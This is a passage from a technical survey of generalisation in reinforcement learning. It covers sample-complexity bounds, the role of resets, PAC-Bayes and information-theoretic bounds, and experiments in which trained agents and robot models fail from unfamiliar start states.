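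In general, the existence of a good μ doesn't guarantee efficient learning. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, construct environments in which some distribution covers, to within a factor of two, everything the available policies visit. A learner that has only a class of policies to choose from still needs a number of samples exponential in the episode length, even with a simulator that it can start from any state. The useful states are such a small share of all states that the learner almost never picks one.

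The policy class also matters. The bound holds for any π, but M includes improvements that a limited class may not be able to make. In the hall from earlier, the best threshold depends on how often the robot starts in each position. Suppose it starts at positions 1, 2 and 3 in 40%, 25% and 35% of training episodes, but in 40%, 35% and 25% of evaluation episodes. Training selects "always left", which fails from position 2, so it fails in 35% of evaluation episodes. The largest ratio of evaluation share to training share is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. M can't fall below 0.25, because any threshold that succeeds from position 2 fails from position 1 or 3. Each episode has a single decision, so γ is effectively zero and the bound is 1.4 · 0.25 = 0.35, which equals the observed gap.

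### What the ability to reset adds

Training from μ requires a way to put the agent into chosen states. Theorists distinguish two kinds of reset that require less than a simulator that can start from any state. With μ-resets, the learner can start an episode from a state drawn from a fixed distribution μ. With a local simulator, it can return to any state it has already visited. Language models are easier to reset than physical robots. A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, so its state is the prompt and the text so far. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that a reset then only involves feeding the prompt and partial answer back in.

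Resets add little when the learner can keep a table of all states. The known sample requirements are then nearly the same with and without a full simulator, according to *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021). But the same paper proves an exponential difference for large state spaces, even if the optimal values are exactly a weighted sum of known features and the best action is clearly better than the rest. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) avoids the exponential sample requirement by letting the learner return to earlier states of the same episode.

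*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) goes beyond weighted sums to general classes of value functions, such as neural networks. Suppose a candidate value function gives the current state a value of 1 and the two equally likely next states values of 0 and 2, with no reward or discounting. The candidate is consistent, since the next values average 1. But any single visit shows a discrepancy of 1, so the learner can't tell whether the candidate is wrong or the outcome was random. With a local simulator, the learner can return to the state and repeat the action 100 times. Averaging the results reduces the expected squared discrepancy from 1 to 0.01.

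Earlier methods avoided this problem only by assuming a much richer class of candidates. Mhammedi and colleagues assume only a class that contains the optimal values, and an environment in which some distribution covers the visits of all policies reasonably well. The learner doesn't have to know this distribution. Their general algorithm, SimGolf, needs few samples but too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, is computationally efficient under stronger assumptions. Both use resets only in training, so the finished policy can run without them.

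Learners that are given a class of policies instead of a class of value functions benefit less from resets. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, a classical method, uses μ-resets to choose the last action of the episode, then the one before it, and so on, much as the agent worked backwards in the corridor. It works with a moderate number of samples if μ covers the states the policies visit and if, for every policy in the class, the class also contains the best improvement on it.

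Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that μ-resets can be useless without such a rich class. In their example, the agent must follow a secret sequence of moves, and practically every observation is new, so it can't recognise where it is. A quarter of the resets lead to the correct track, a quarter to a decoy track on which the last move has the opposite effect, and half to states that give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The correct sequence always succeeds on the correct track and always fails on the decoy, so its success rate is 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2. Changing its last move swaps the results on the two tracks, and any other sequence ends in the random states. Every sequence therefore succeeds half the time, so the agent can't learn the secret sequence from the results.

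With a local simulator as well, the learner could return to the same final observation, try both moves and find out which track it was on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that combines both kinds of reset. For any policy class, it finds a policy close to the best in that class from a moderate number of samples. This requires that a small set of hidden states determines everything that happens and that each observation comes from only one of them. It also requires μ to satisfy a stricter condition, called pushforward coverage, in which μ gives each state at least 1/C of the probability that any single action leads there.

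Their impossibility result for μ-resets alone relies on a policy class that doesn't contain the optimal policy. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, studies classes that do contain it. The number of samples can still grow exponentially with the episode length H, even if no policy visits any state more than four times as often as μ does. Pushforward coverage reduces the exponent to the order of √H. Working backwards in blocks of about √H steps makes this possible, because errors can then multiply by C only between blocks and not at every step. But for 100 steps, two actions and C = 8, the upper bound still exceeds 10^24 episodes. Li only sketches the proofs of the two lower bounds and reports that the results came from the language model GPT 5.6 Pro, so the results need independent checking.

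## From sampled start states to new ones

A designer typically trains the agent on a few hundred levels drawn from ρ. The mismatch ratio is then infinite, because training never starts on any other level. But if new levels also come from ρ, a policy's results on the training levels are still evidence about its results on new ones. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of training levels and on how the designer arrived at the policy.

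### One policy, fixed in advance

Suppose a designer settles on a policy, then draws n start states from ρ and runs the policy once from each. Returns lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample mean exceeds the true mean by t or more with probability at most

exp(−2nt²).

With n = 1,000, this probability is 5% when t = √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039. So if the policy succeeds in 900 of the 1,000 runs, the designer can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 86.1%.

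The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(λS), where S is the sum of the n differences between each return and the true mean, and λ is a positive number. The probability that S reaches nt is at most the expected value of exp(λS) divided by exp(λnt). Because the draws are independent, this expected value is a product of n factors, each at most exp(λ²/8) for returns between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt). Choosing λ = 4t minimizes this bound and gives exp(−2nt²).

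*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) uses a two-sided version that also covers sample means that are too low. This widens the margin slightly, to 0.043.

The number of possible start states doesn't appear in the bound, so 1,000 draws give the same guarantee for a billion levels as for 100 cells. Extra runs from the same start states help less than runs from new ones. A million runs on 10 levels measure the policy's value on those levels precisely, but the sample still contains only 10 levels. The bound covers only average performance across start states. A fatal start state with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000.

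### A policy chosen by its results

This bound does not apply to a policy chosen in training because it does well on the sample. Suppose there are 1,024 policies, and each succeeds from a random half of all start states. Each has a 1/1,024 chance of succeeding from all 10 sampled start states, so on average one policy has a perfect score. A designer who picks the policy with the best score will probably get one that succeeds from every sampled start state but fails from half of all start states.

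The union bound deals with this by covering all the candidates at once. The probability that the sample is misleading about at least one of N policies is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities. To keep the total below δ, we allow each policy only δ/N, which gives a margin of

t = √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) ).

Because the logarithm grows slowly, having a million candidate policies raises the margin for 1,000 start states only from 0.039 to 0.092. But a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. Bringing the margin down to 0.1 would take 22 million / 0.02, or about 1.1 billion, start states. With the 200 training levels of Procgen's easier setting, the margin is about 235, which is too large to constrain returns between 0 and 1.

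The requirement is so large partly because the bound counts every parameter setting separately, even when many produce the same behaviour, and because it covers policies that training would never find. A designer can avoid this count by testing the finished policy on start states held back from training, but such a test doesn't explain when training will produce a good policy.

### Scoring every policy on the same scenarios

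A further complication in reinforcement learning, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that each policy generates its own episodes, so changing the policy changes the data. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, every candidate is scored on the same examples.

PEGASUS removes this complication with the list of random numbers it attaches to each start state. Ng and Jordan call a start state with its list a scenario. They draw a sample of scenarios and run every candidate policy on it, so all policies are run with the same random numbers. A policy's score is then an ordinary average over a fixed sample, so results from supervised learning apply.

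One of these results replaces the number of parameter settings with a measure of how varied the policies' behaviour can be. For policies that choose between two actions, this measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of states on which the policies can produce every combination of actions. For example, the robot in the hall turns left below a threshold and right elsewhere. It can turn either way at any single position, but no threshold makes it turn right at one position and left at a later one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even if the threshold can take infinitely many values.

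Ng and Jordan show how many scenarios are enough to estimate the value of every policy in the class to within ε. This number is polynomial in the class's VC dimension, 1/ε and 1/(1−γ), and it doesn't depend on the number of states or the complexity of the environment. The policy with the highest estimate then has a value within 2ε of the best in the class, because the estimates for the two policies can each be off by up to ε.

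With infinitely many actions, a simple policy class isn't enough to guarantee accurate estimates. Suppose every action earns a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each policy always takes one particular action. Every policy is then worth zero. But the simulator may use a different rule for each action to turn a random number into a reward. With infinitely many such rules, some action can earn 1 in every scenario of any finite sample, so its policy appears to be worth 1. The problem disappears if the simulator uses one rule for all actions, such as −1 for numbers up to 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Ng and Jordan's guarantee for infinitely many actions therefore also requires the simulator to respond simply and smoothly to the policies.

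In their experiments on a five-by-five grid with noisy moves, they tried all 65,536 policies that map eight possible observations to four moves, and found good ones using surprisingly few scenarios. Scrambling the simulator's use of random numbers made the results slightly worse, as they had predicted.

In a harder test, they trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal one kilometre away, using a policy with 30 weights and a sample of 30 scenarios. They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. The longest ride was about 1.07 km, whereas earlier learners had taken about 7 km. However, the designers had chosen suitable features and typical start states by hand, and had added rewards for progress towards the goal. If each weight has 32 bits, the union bound gives a margin of 3.3 here, which is too large to be useful.

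### Bounds for larger policies

Wang and colleagues extend this approach to policies with many parameters, using Rademacher complexity. This measures how closely the best-matching policy's returns fit labels of +1 or −1 assigned to the scenarios by coin toss. If some policy can match almost any labelling, a high score on the sample may reflect only which scenarios happened to be drawn.

When the environment, the reward and the policy all respond smoothly to small changes, this complexity is at most on the order of

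β√(m/n),

where m is the number of parameters and n the number of training episodes. β is the most that the return can change per unit of change in the parameters. It can be enormous in long episodes. If a small difference between two states can grow by 10% per step, it can become about 200,000 times larger over 128 steps.

Because m appears under the root, the number of episodes needed still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as it does with the union bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be extremely large for big networks and doesn't explain why such networks generalise. In their simulation with 128 training episodes, smoothing the policy's output reduced a measure of its sensitivity from 2.2 million to 33,000, but the generalisation gap fell only from 0.55 to 0.47. The measure was a poor guide to how much better smoother policies generalised.

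PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting parameters. The designer chooses a probability distribution over policies, called the prior, before seeing the training start states. Training then produces a second distribution, Q, and the agent draws its policy from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean return is at least the sample mean minus

2√( 2(KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n−1) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If training narrows the prior to a region that originally held a share p of its probability, KL is ln(1/p). If that region contains a single policy out of N equally likely ones, KL is ln N, which is again the logarithm of the number of policies. KL is smaller when good policies fill a larger region. With a KL of 100 and δ = 0.05, about 100,000 start states bring the margin below 0.1, however many parameters the network has.

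One way to obtain such a region is to add random noise to the trained parameters. Too little noise concentrates Q in a tiny region, which makes KL large, while too much makes the policy perform poorly. The guarantee applies to the noisy policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with noise may therefore improve generalisation, but they don't calculate a PAC-Bayes guarantee for a trained agent.

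Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, base their bound on how much the policy reveals about its training levels. They treat each level as an instance, a rule that always gives the same result for the same sequence of actions. An agent can therefore recognise a level and replay what worked. In a platform game, for example, it may take a running jump because it remembers that the landing spot is safe. A cautious policy that would also work on new levels is slower, so training on a fixed set of levels favours memorisation.

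Their bound on the average generalisation gap shrinks as the number of levels grows. It increases with the mutual information between the levels and the policy, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If training would produce the same policy from any sample of levels, the mutual information is zero and so is the expected gap.

Bertran and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin at the end of the level. They compared ordinary training with methods designed to limit memorisation. One penalised large weights and masked parts of the image. Another trained separate policies on different subsets of the levels and acted on their average, so that a trick specific to one subset had less influence.

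| Training | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 levels, ordinary method | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| 500 levels, weight penalty and masking | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| 500 levels, averaged policies | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The ordinary agent reached the coin on 97% of training levels but only 75% of new ones. For a policy fixed in advance, the success rate on 500 levels would exceed the true rate by more than 5.5 percentage points only 5% of the time. Nearly all of the 23-point gap must therefore come from training on those levels. The agent trained on unlimited levels had the lowest training score and the highest score on new levels, which fits the idea that memorisation helps only on familiar levels.

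### Why an unfamiliar level hides part of the state

These bounds compare a policy's results on the training levels with its results on new ones, but they don't show whether doing as well as possible on the training levels is the right aim. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this is often the wrong aim, even when the agent sees the full state and new levels come from the same distribution.

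They give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or it can read a hand-drawn map that always shows where the otters are. After enough training on a limited set of zoos, it reads all of their maps correctly, so relying on the map is the best policy in the sampled zoos. But if it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better in new zoos.

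The map contains all the necessary information, so one policy is best in every zoo, as the theorem for fully observed environments requires. But the robot can't learn from the training zoos how to read every new map. Several environments are consistent with what it has seen, and the same map may indicate a different enclosure in each, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from the robot.

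Ghosh and colleagues make this precise with the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment. Each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random from those consistent with the training data, weighted by how plausible each is. If the weights are right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

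The best policy for new levels may therefore need memory or randomness, as in the earlier examples with hidden states. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. A standard learning algorithm produces a policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture. This is optimal on the training pictures, but when the agent misjudges a new picture, it repeats its mistake until the episode ends.

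Suppose the agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, there are ten categories, and γ = 0.99. An agent that repeats a wrong guess forever has a loss of 100 on that picture, so its average loss is 10. An agent that rules out each wrong answer makes at most nine mistakes, so its average loss is below 0.9. Both agents do equally well on the training pictures, where the first guess is always right.

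An agent without memory does best by guessing at random. Suppose only two categories are plausible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and there is no discounting. If the agent guesses them with probabilities q and 1−q, it needs 0.9/q + 0.1/(1−q) guesses on average. This is lowest when q and 1−q are proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, which makes them 75% and 25%. The agent then makes 0.6 mistakes on average. If it guessed with the original probabilities of 90% and 10%, it would make one mistake on average.

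No single amount of randomness solves the problem, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be about the level it is in. Combining the best policies for each plausible environment isn't enough either. For example, looking through windows can be the best choice for a robot that doesn't know how to read the map, even though reading the map correctly would be better in every zoo.

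Computing the best policy for this problem exactly is impractical, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels. LEEP did better on new levels in three games and equally well in the fourth. When they reduced the maze game to 50 training levels, PPO's performance on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than its initial random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

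Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate all the environments that fit the data. Some of the benefit came from combining policies, since an ensemble without the disagreement penalty also beat PPO on the maze game, though by less.

### When similar environments are not enough

Whether learning becomes easy when environments are sufficiently alike depends on what they have in common, as Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) show in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*. They study a distribution over environments with the same states, actions and start state. Under a condition called Weak Proximity, the rewards and transition probabilities differ only slightly between environments, and a single policy is close to optimal from the start state in all of them.

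Even then, no method can always find a policy that does well on average with a number of simulator calls polynomial in the episode length, the number of actions and the number of state features. This holds even if each environment is easy to solve, and the learner can try any action from any state and draw unlimited new environments. So even with enough training levels to judge every policy accurately, finding a good one may take an infeasible number of simulator calls.

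Malik and colleagues' stricter condition, Strong Proximity, requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state. This matters because a learner makes many wrong moves, and a policy that is good only from the start state may be useless after one. For environments that meet this condition and share deterministic transitions, they give an efficient algorithm that needs only ordinary episodes from the start state. Their negative result is for the worst case, so typical families of levels may be easier.

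### How many start states agents have needed

In experiments from 2018 to 2020, the number of start states agents had to train on to perform well from new ones varied widely between tasks. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents on between 1 and 100 random seeds, each of which fixed a start state, and tested them on 100 others. About ten seeds were enough for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum.

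In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position varies with the seed. Training on five seeds was enough for good results on new positions. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the test start states by a constant to spread them more widely than in training. The average returns were as follows (closer to zero is better).

| Training seeds | Same spread as training | 20 times wider | 100 times wider |
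|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the first five seeds, and it largely carried over to the wider spread. These seed counts are tiny compared with the billion or so start states in the union bound. So few may have been enough because one smooth rule for throwing works for all box positions, and the simulator has few misleading patterns to learn instead. Start states from a different distribution raise other problems, which are covered later.

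Small changes to the task sharply raised the number of training seeds needed to avoid overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one to hit, it still overfitted with 100 seeds. In cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it did not overfit when it received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clearly did when it received images. In another task, where the agent uncovered a handwritten digit piece by piece and had to identify it, a generalisation gap remained even with 10,000 training images.

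They also tested whether agents could memorise. In Cartpole with altered rewards, an agent trained on one seed learned the arbitrary pattern, while one trained on 100 seeds mostly ignored it and learned the true task. But in the digit task, a larger network memorised random labels for all 10,000 training images. A bound that covers every policy such a network can represent is uninformative at that sample size, because it must allow for policies that only memorise. Whether the network generalises depends on which policy training finds.

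*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) reported that early studies of mazes, continuous control and CoinRun all found that more training seeds improved generalisation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommended 500 training levels for Procgen's 16 games, because generalisation was only beginning to take effect at around that number. Agents still overfitted heavily in most of the games.

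*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) gives the standard training length as 25 million steps for the 200 levels of easy mode and 200 million for the 500 levels of hard mode. That averages 125,000 steps per level in easy mode and 400,000 in hard mode, so the agents had plenty of experience of each level but saw few levels. PPO had a significant generalisation gap in every game. A small gap didn't always mean that the agents played new levels well, since in some games they did almost as badly on the training levels.

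## How trained agents do from unfamiliar start states

The bounds for new start states apply only if those states come from the same distribution as the training start states. In use, an agent may also have to start where it was rarely or never placed in training. Several groups have tested this by changing only the agent's start state. Agents that almost never fail from their usual start states often fail from these unfamiliar ones, even when another policy succeeds from the same states.

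### Taking over from another agent

Lan and colleagues tested agents by starting them in the middle of another agent's successful run, a method they call relay evaluation. They used four simulated robots that earn rewards by moving forward without falling: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls.

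For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, which makes 160 agents. The algorithms were PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3, and a version of PPO designed to withstand small disturbances to the agent's observations. The test works as follows:

1. One agent, the "stranger", completes 200 runs, and the experimenters keep the 100 with the highest returns.
2. They pick five states from each of these runs, all with at least 500 steps left to play.
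3. The agent under test starts from each of these 500 states and fails if the robot falls within 500 steps.

As a check, the agents also had to continue from states in their own runs. On Humanoid, PPO agents failed from 3.9% of their own states and 81.6% of other PPO agents' states. SAC agents failed from 0.92% of their own states and 38.0% of other SAC agents' states. The agents in each comparison used the same algorithm and differed only in their random training seed.

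| Robot | SAC: own states → other SAC agents' | TD3: own → others' | PPO: own → others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

Ant did much better than the others, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to tip over. Results also varied a lot within each cell. The 38.0% for SAC on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so some SAC agents took over fairly well and others hardly ever did.

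Return from the usual start states did not predict which agents would do well from unfamiliar ones. On Humanoid, the agents trained to withstand disturbed observations had the highest ordinary return, about 6,600 compared with 5,600 for SAC. But they failed from 63–68% of the states reached by separately trained SAC, TD3 and PPO agents, whereas SAC agents failed from 34–49%. Small observation errors leave an agent near the states it usually visits, but taking over from another agent does not.

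These failures barely affect an average guarantee if handovers are rare under ρ. But if one episode in ten began with a handover from another PPO agent, a PPO agent that otherwise fails in 3.9% of episodes would fail in about 12%.

### Why the handovers fail

Lan and colleagues took 5,000 states from the runs of six Humanoid agents, two trained with each of SAC, TD3 and PPO, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar states close together on a flat map. The agents' states barely overlapped, even when two agents shared an algorithm. Each SAC agent they watched had its own fixed upper-body posture and its own way of balancing. An agent that takes over from another therefore first has to change the robot's posture without falling. Most failures happened during this change. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents, they eventually failed in 38% of cases, with 21% failing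 within 50 steps and 31% within 100.

This fits the earlier point that learners find out little about states their own policy rarely visits.

But unfamiliarity only partly explains the failures. Lan and colleagues report that the states the agents visited were just as separate for the other robots, including Ant, which rarely failed. An unfamiliar state seems to be dangerous mainly when a few wrong actions can end the run.

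The failure rates also depend on which strangers are used. When the strangers were SAC agents trained with randomly varied settings, SAC agents failed from only 16.6% of the strangers' Humanoid states. Lan and colleagues suggest that taking over was easier because some of these strangers ran more slowly. So 81.6% and 38.0% are averages over particular sets of handovers, and the rate over all controllable states could be higher or lower.

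An agent's value estimates might at least help identify states from which it will fail. SAC learns to estimate the value of each action, and on Humanoid this estimate averaged 103 in states from which the agent went on to fail, 305 in other agents' states from which it succeeded, and 590 in its own states. The estimate would still be a crude warning signal. The first two groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 136 and 182, and on Hopper their averages are close, at 337 and 355. Stopping the agent whenever its estimate was well below 590 would also rule out many states it can handle. When it succeeded from other agents' states, it collected almost the same return as those agents did.

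### Changing one feature of a game

A handover changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the failure. Witty and colleagues built a copy of Amidar in which they could edit individual features of the board. They trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action from the screen image, and tested them from three kinds of states:

- On-policy states are those that the agent's own policy visits.
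- Off-policy states are reachable, but the agent's own policy doesn't visit them. To produce these, Witty and colleagues handed the agent a game that a person or another agent had begun, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through.
- Unreachable states can't occur in the ordinary game at all. The experimenters moved the player to a random position, filled in one to four segments of the track, added a segment, shifted an enemy along its path, or removed up to four enemies.

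An agent may do well from off-policy states only because it visited them during training. For example, in a small grid, an agent that keeps a separate entry for every state could explore all the reachable states and act perfectly in them, but it would have no information about an adjacent unreachable cell.

Moving the player and filling in segments reduced the agent's performance the most. On the board with one filled segment described earlier, the agent scored about a tenth as much as usual. After such changes, it mostly stood still and often lost without crossing a segment. These two changes also moved the network's internal activations furthest from those of its training states, which suggests that it had not learned to represent the player's position or the filled segments separately from the rest of the screen.

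Training until the ordinary score stopped rising reduced the score from changed starts slightly. The ordinary score is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training an agent that will have to start elsewhere.

The networks consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, and the overestimates were largest where the agents scored worst. In on-policy states the errors were small, some positive and some negative. These overestimates are compatible with what Lan and colleagues found for SAC, since an estimate can be lower than usual and still be far too high. An agent therefore can't safely rely on its value estimate in an unfamiliar state.

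### Wider starting postures

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, changed only the width of the start-state distribution. Standard simulations of walking robots start each joint very close to its default angle, so the start state is nearly the same every time. Reda and colleagues instead drew each angle from a fraction κ of the joint's full range. They compared TD3 policies trained on the narrow distribution with policies trained on a distribution as wide as the one used in the test, and averaged the scores over ten training runs. The scores for Walker2D were as follows.

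| Width of test starts (κ) | Trained on narrow starts | Trained on matching starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 |
| 0.5 | 199 | 1,792 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 1,256 |
| 1 | 10 | 585 |

At κ = 0.3, the narrowly trained policy loses about three quarters of its score, whereas the policy with matching training loses only 4%. Both policies use the same robot body and training algorithm, so the difference comes from where training episodes began.

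Other robots were less sensitive. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that can't easily fall over, narrow training did slightly better even at κ = 1 (2,118 against 2,001). Ant kept about half of its score (1,647 against 3,139). Reda and colleagues explain that these two bodies are stable once they drop to the ground, so they soon settle into similar states wherever they begin. Their narrowly trained policies may rarely spend long in unfamiliar states.

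The width of the test starts relative to the training starts is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how well an agent will do. In the earlier Thrower task, a much wider spread did little harm, probably because the same way of throwing still worked. A walker that starts with its legs folded, however, has to do something it never needed to do in training.

### Atari games from human start points

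Researchers began testing video-game agents from unfamiliar start states in 2015. The emulator for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, is deterministic, so an agent could score well by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. The standard test guards against this only by making the agent wait for a random number of moves, up to 30, before it takes control. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a harder test, called human starts. For each game, the researchers picked 100 random positions from a professional player's games, started the agent from each, and counted only the points the agent scored itself.

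van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give median scores over 49 games for both tests, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100% is a professional human.

| Agent | Standard starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila DQN | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |

Gorila DQN is a version of DQN in which 100 copies of the agent play in parallel. Nair and colleagues, who developed it, suggest that it held up better because it encountered many more states. Double DQN corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions.

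The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the standard test stops after 5 minutes of play and the human-starts test after 30, including the time the human had already played. DQN's score rose in some games, such as Robotank, where it went from 509% to 863%. The comparison with random play is more informative, because the random player had the same starts and time limits as DQN. DQN never scored below random play from the standard starts, but did in 7 of the 49 games from human starts. In Wizard of Wor, it fell from 67% of the human level to well below random.

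### Robot arms in new starting poses

These experiments date from 2023 or earlier and used small networks, each trained on a single game or robot. Today's robot models are far larger and train on many tasks, so they might cope better with an unusual starting pose.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input and output a robot's movements. Most such models learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but demonstrations also cover only some states. The tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects. Fei and colleagues changed one factor at a time, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the arm's initial pose. According to *Libra-VLA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus varies the initial pose by randomising either the arm's joint angles or the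 gripper's position and orientation.

A new initial pose reduced success by 60 percentage points on average, about twice as much as a change in lighting. None of the ten models succeeded in more than 50.3% of cases. *ΔWAM* (2026) proposes a training method for robot models that also predict future video, and its comparison includes several models that Fei and colleagues didn't test.

| Model | Usual pose | Changed pose | Reported by |
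|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | Fei and colleagues |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | Fei and colleagues |
| HoloBrain0-GD | 96.7% | 58.2% | *ΔWAM* |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6% | 67.9% | *ΔWAM* |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 77.5% | *ΔWAM* |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 89.7% | *ΔWAM* |

Some agents still do much worse from unfamiliar start states, but this is no longer true of all of them. X-VLA's success rate falls by only about 8 points, while OpenVLA-OFT's falls by 60, although their ordinary success rates are within a point of each other. Newer models aren't always better, since HoloBrain0-GD and ABot-M0, both from 2026, do worse than X-VLA, from 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a version of ABot-M0 built on a different language model. This version succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks but in only 942 of 1,550 (60.8%)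 with changed initial poses, which was worse than its results with new camera angles, lighting or backgrounds.

Robustness to one change also doesn't carry over to others. X-VLA succeeds in only 23.4% of tasks when the camera moves. Figures for a single model can differ widely too. *ΔWAM* lists a 6.0% success rate for π0 with changed poses and 40.8% for a rerun of the same model, so small differences between individual entries in the table mean little.

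The position of the objects is part of the start state as well. Several models did almost as well as before when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects to the scene, but much worse when they moved the object that the robot had to pick up. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects usually are. (Models also tended to fetch the usual object when the instruction named a different one, but that is a failure to follow the goal, which a later section covers.)

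### Whether the new starts were hopeless

All these results are open to the objection that some of the unfamiliar start states may be unrecoverable. The agent fails from those states, but its gap is zero because no policy could succeed from them. To rule this out, an experiment has to show that another policy succeeds from the same states.

Relay evaluation includes this check. On Humanoid, PPO strangers succeeded 96.1% of the time from the states they supplied, while the other PPO agents succeeded 18.4% of the time from those states. The average gap is therefore at least 77.7 percentage points, and unrecoverable states can explain very little of the failure rate.

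The simulator's definition of a fall might still be too strict. Lan and colleagues checked this by letting the robot continue after a fall and counting a run as a failure only if its return was below 500, compared with a normal return of about 2,800. SAC's failure rate with SAC strangers fell only from 38.0% to 30.6%. A change to SAC's training, described in the next section, reduced the original 38.0% to 5.8%, so most of the failures were avoidable.

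Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each type of edited board. These agents reached 94% of the ordinary agent's usual score with an added segment, 90% with the player moved, 77% with segments filled in and 74% with an enemy shifted, so those boards were clearly playable. With enemies removed, the figure was only 14%. Fewer enemies should not make the game harder, so that agent probably learned badly, and its score can't be used to judge how much the original agent lost. The off-policy tests had no such check, even though the player may be right next to an enemy after 20 random actions.

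In Reda and colleagues' experiment, policies trained and tested on the same distribution of starts score 1,792 at κ = 0.5. The narrowly trained policies score 199 from that distribution, so most of their loss was avoidable. At κ = 1, the policies with matching training score only 585. This may be because no policy could do well from many of those starts, or because the wider distribution is harder to learn from, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

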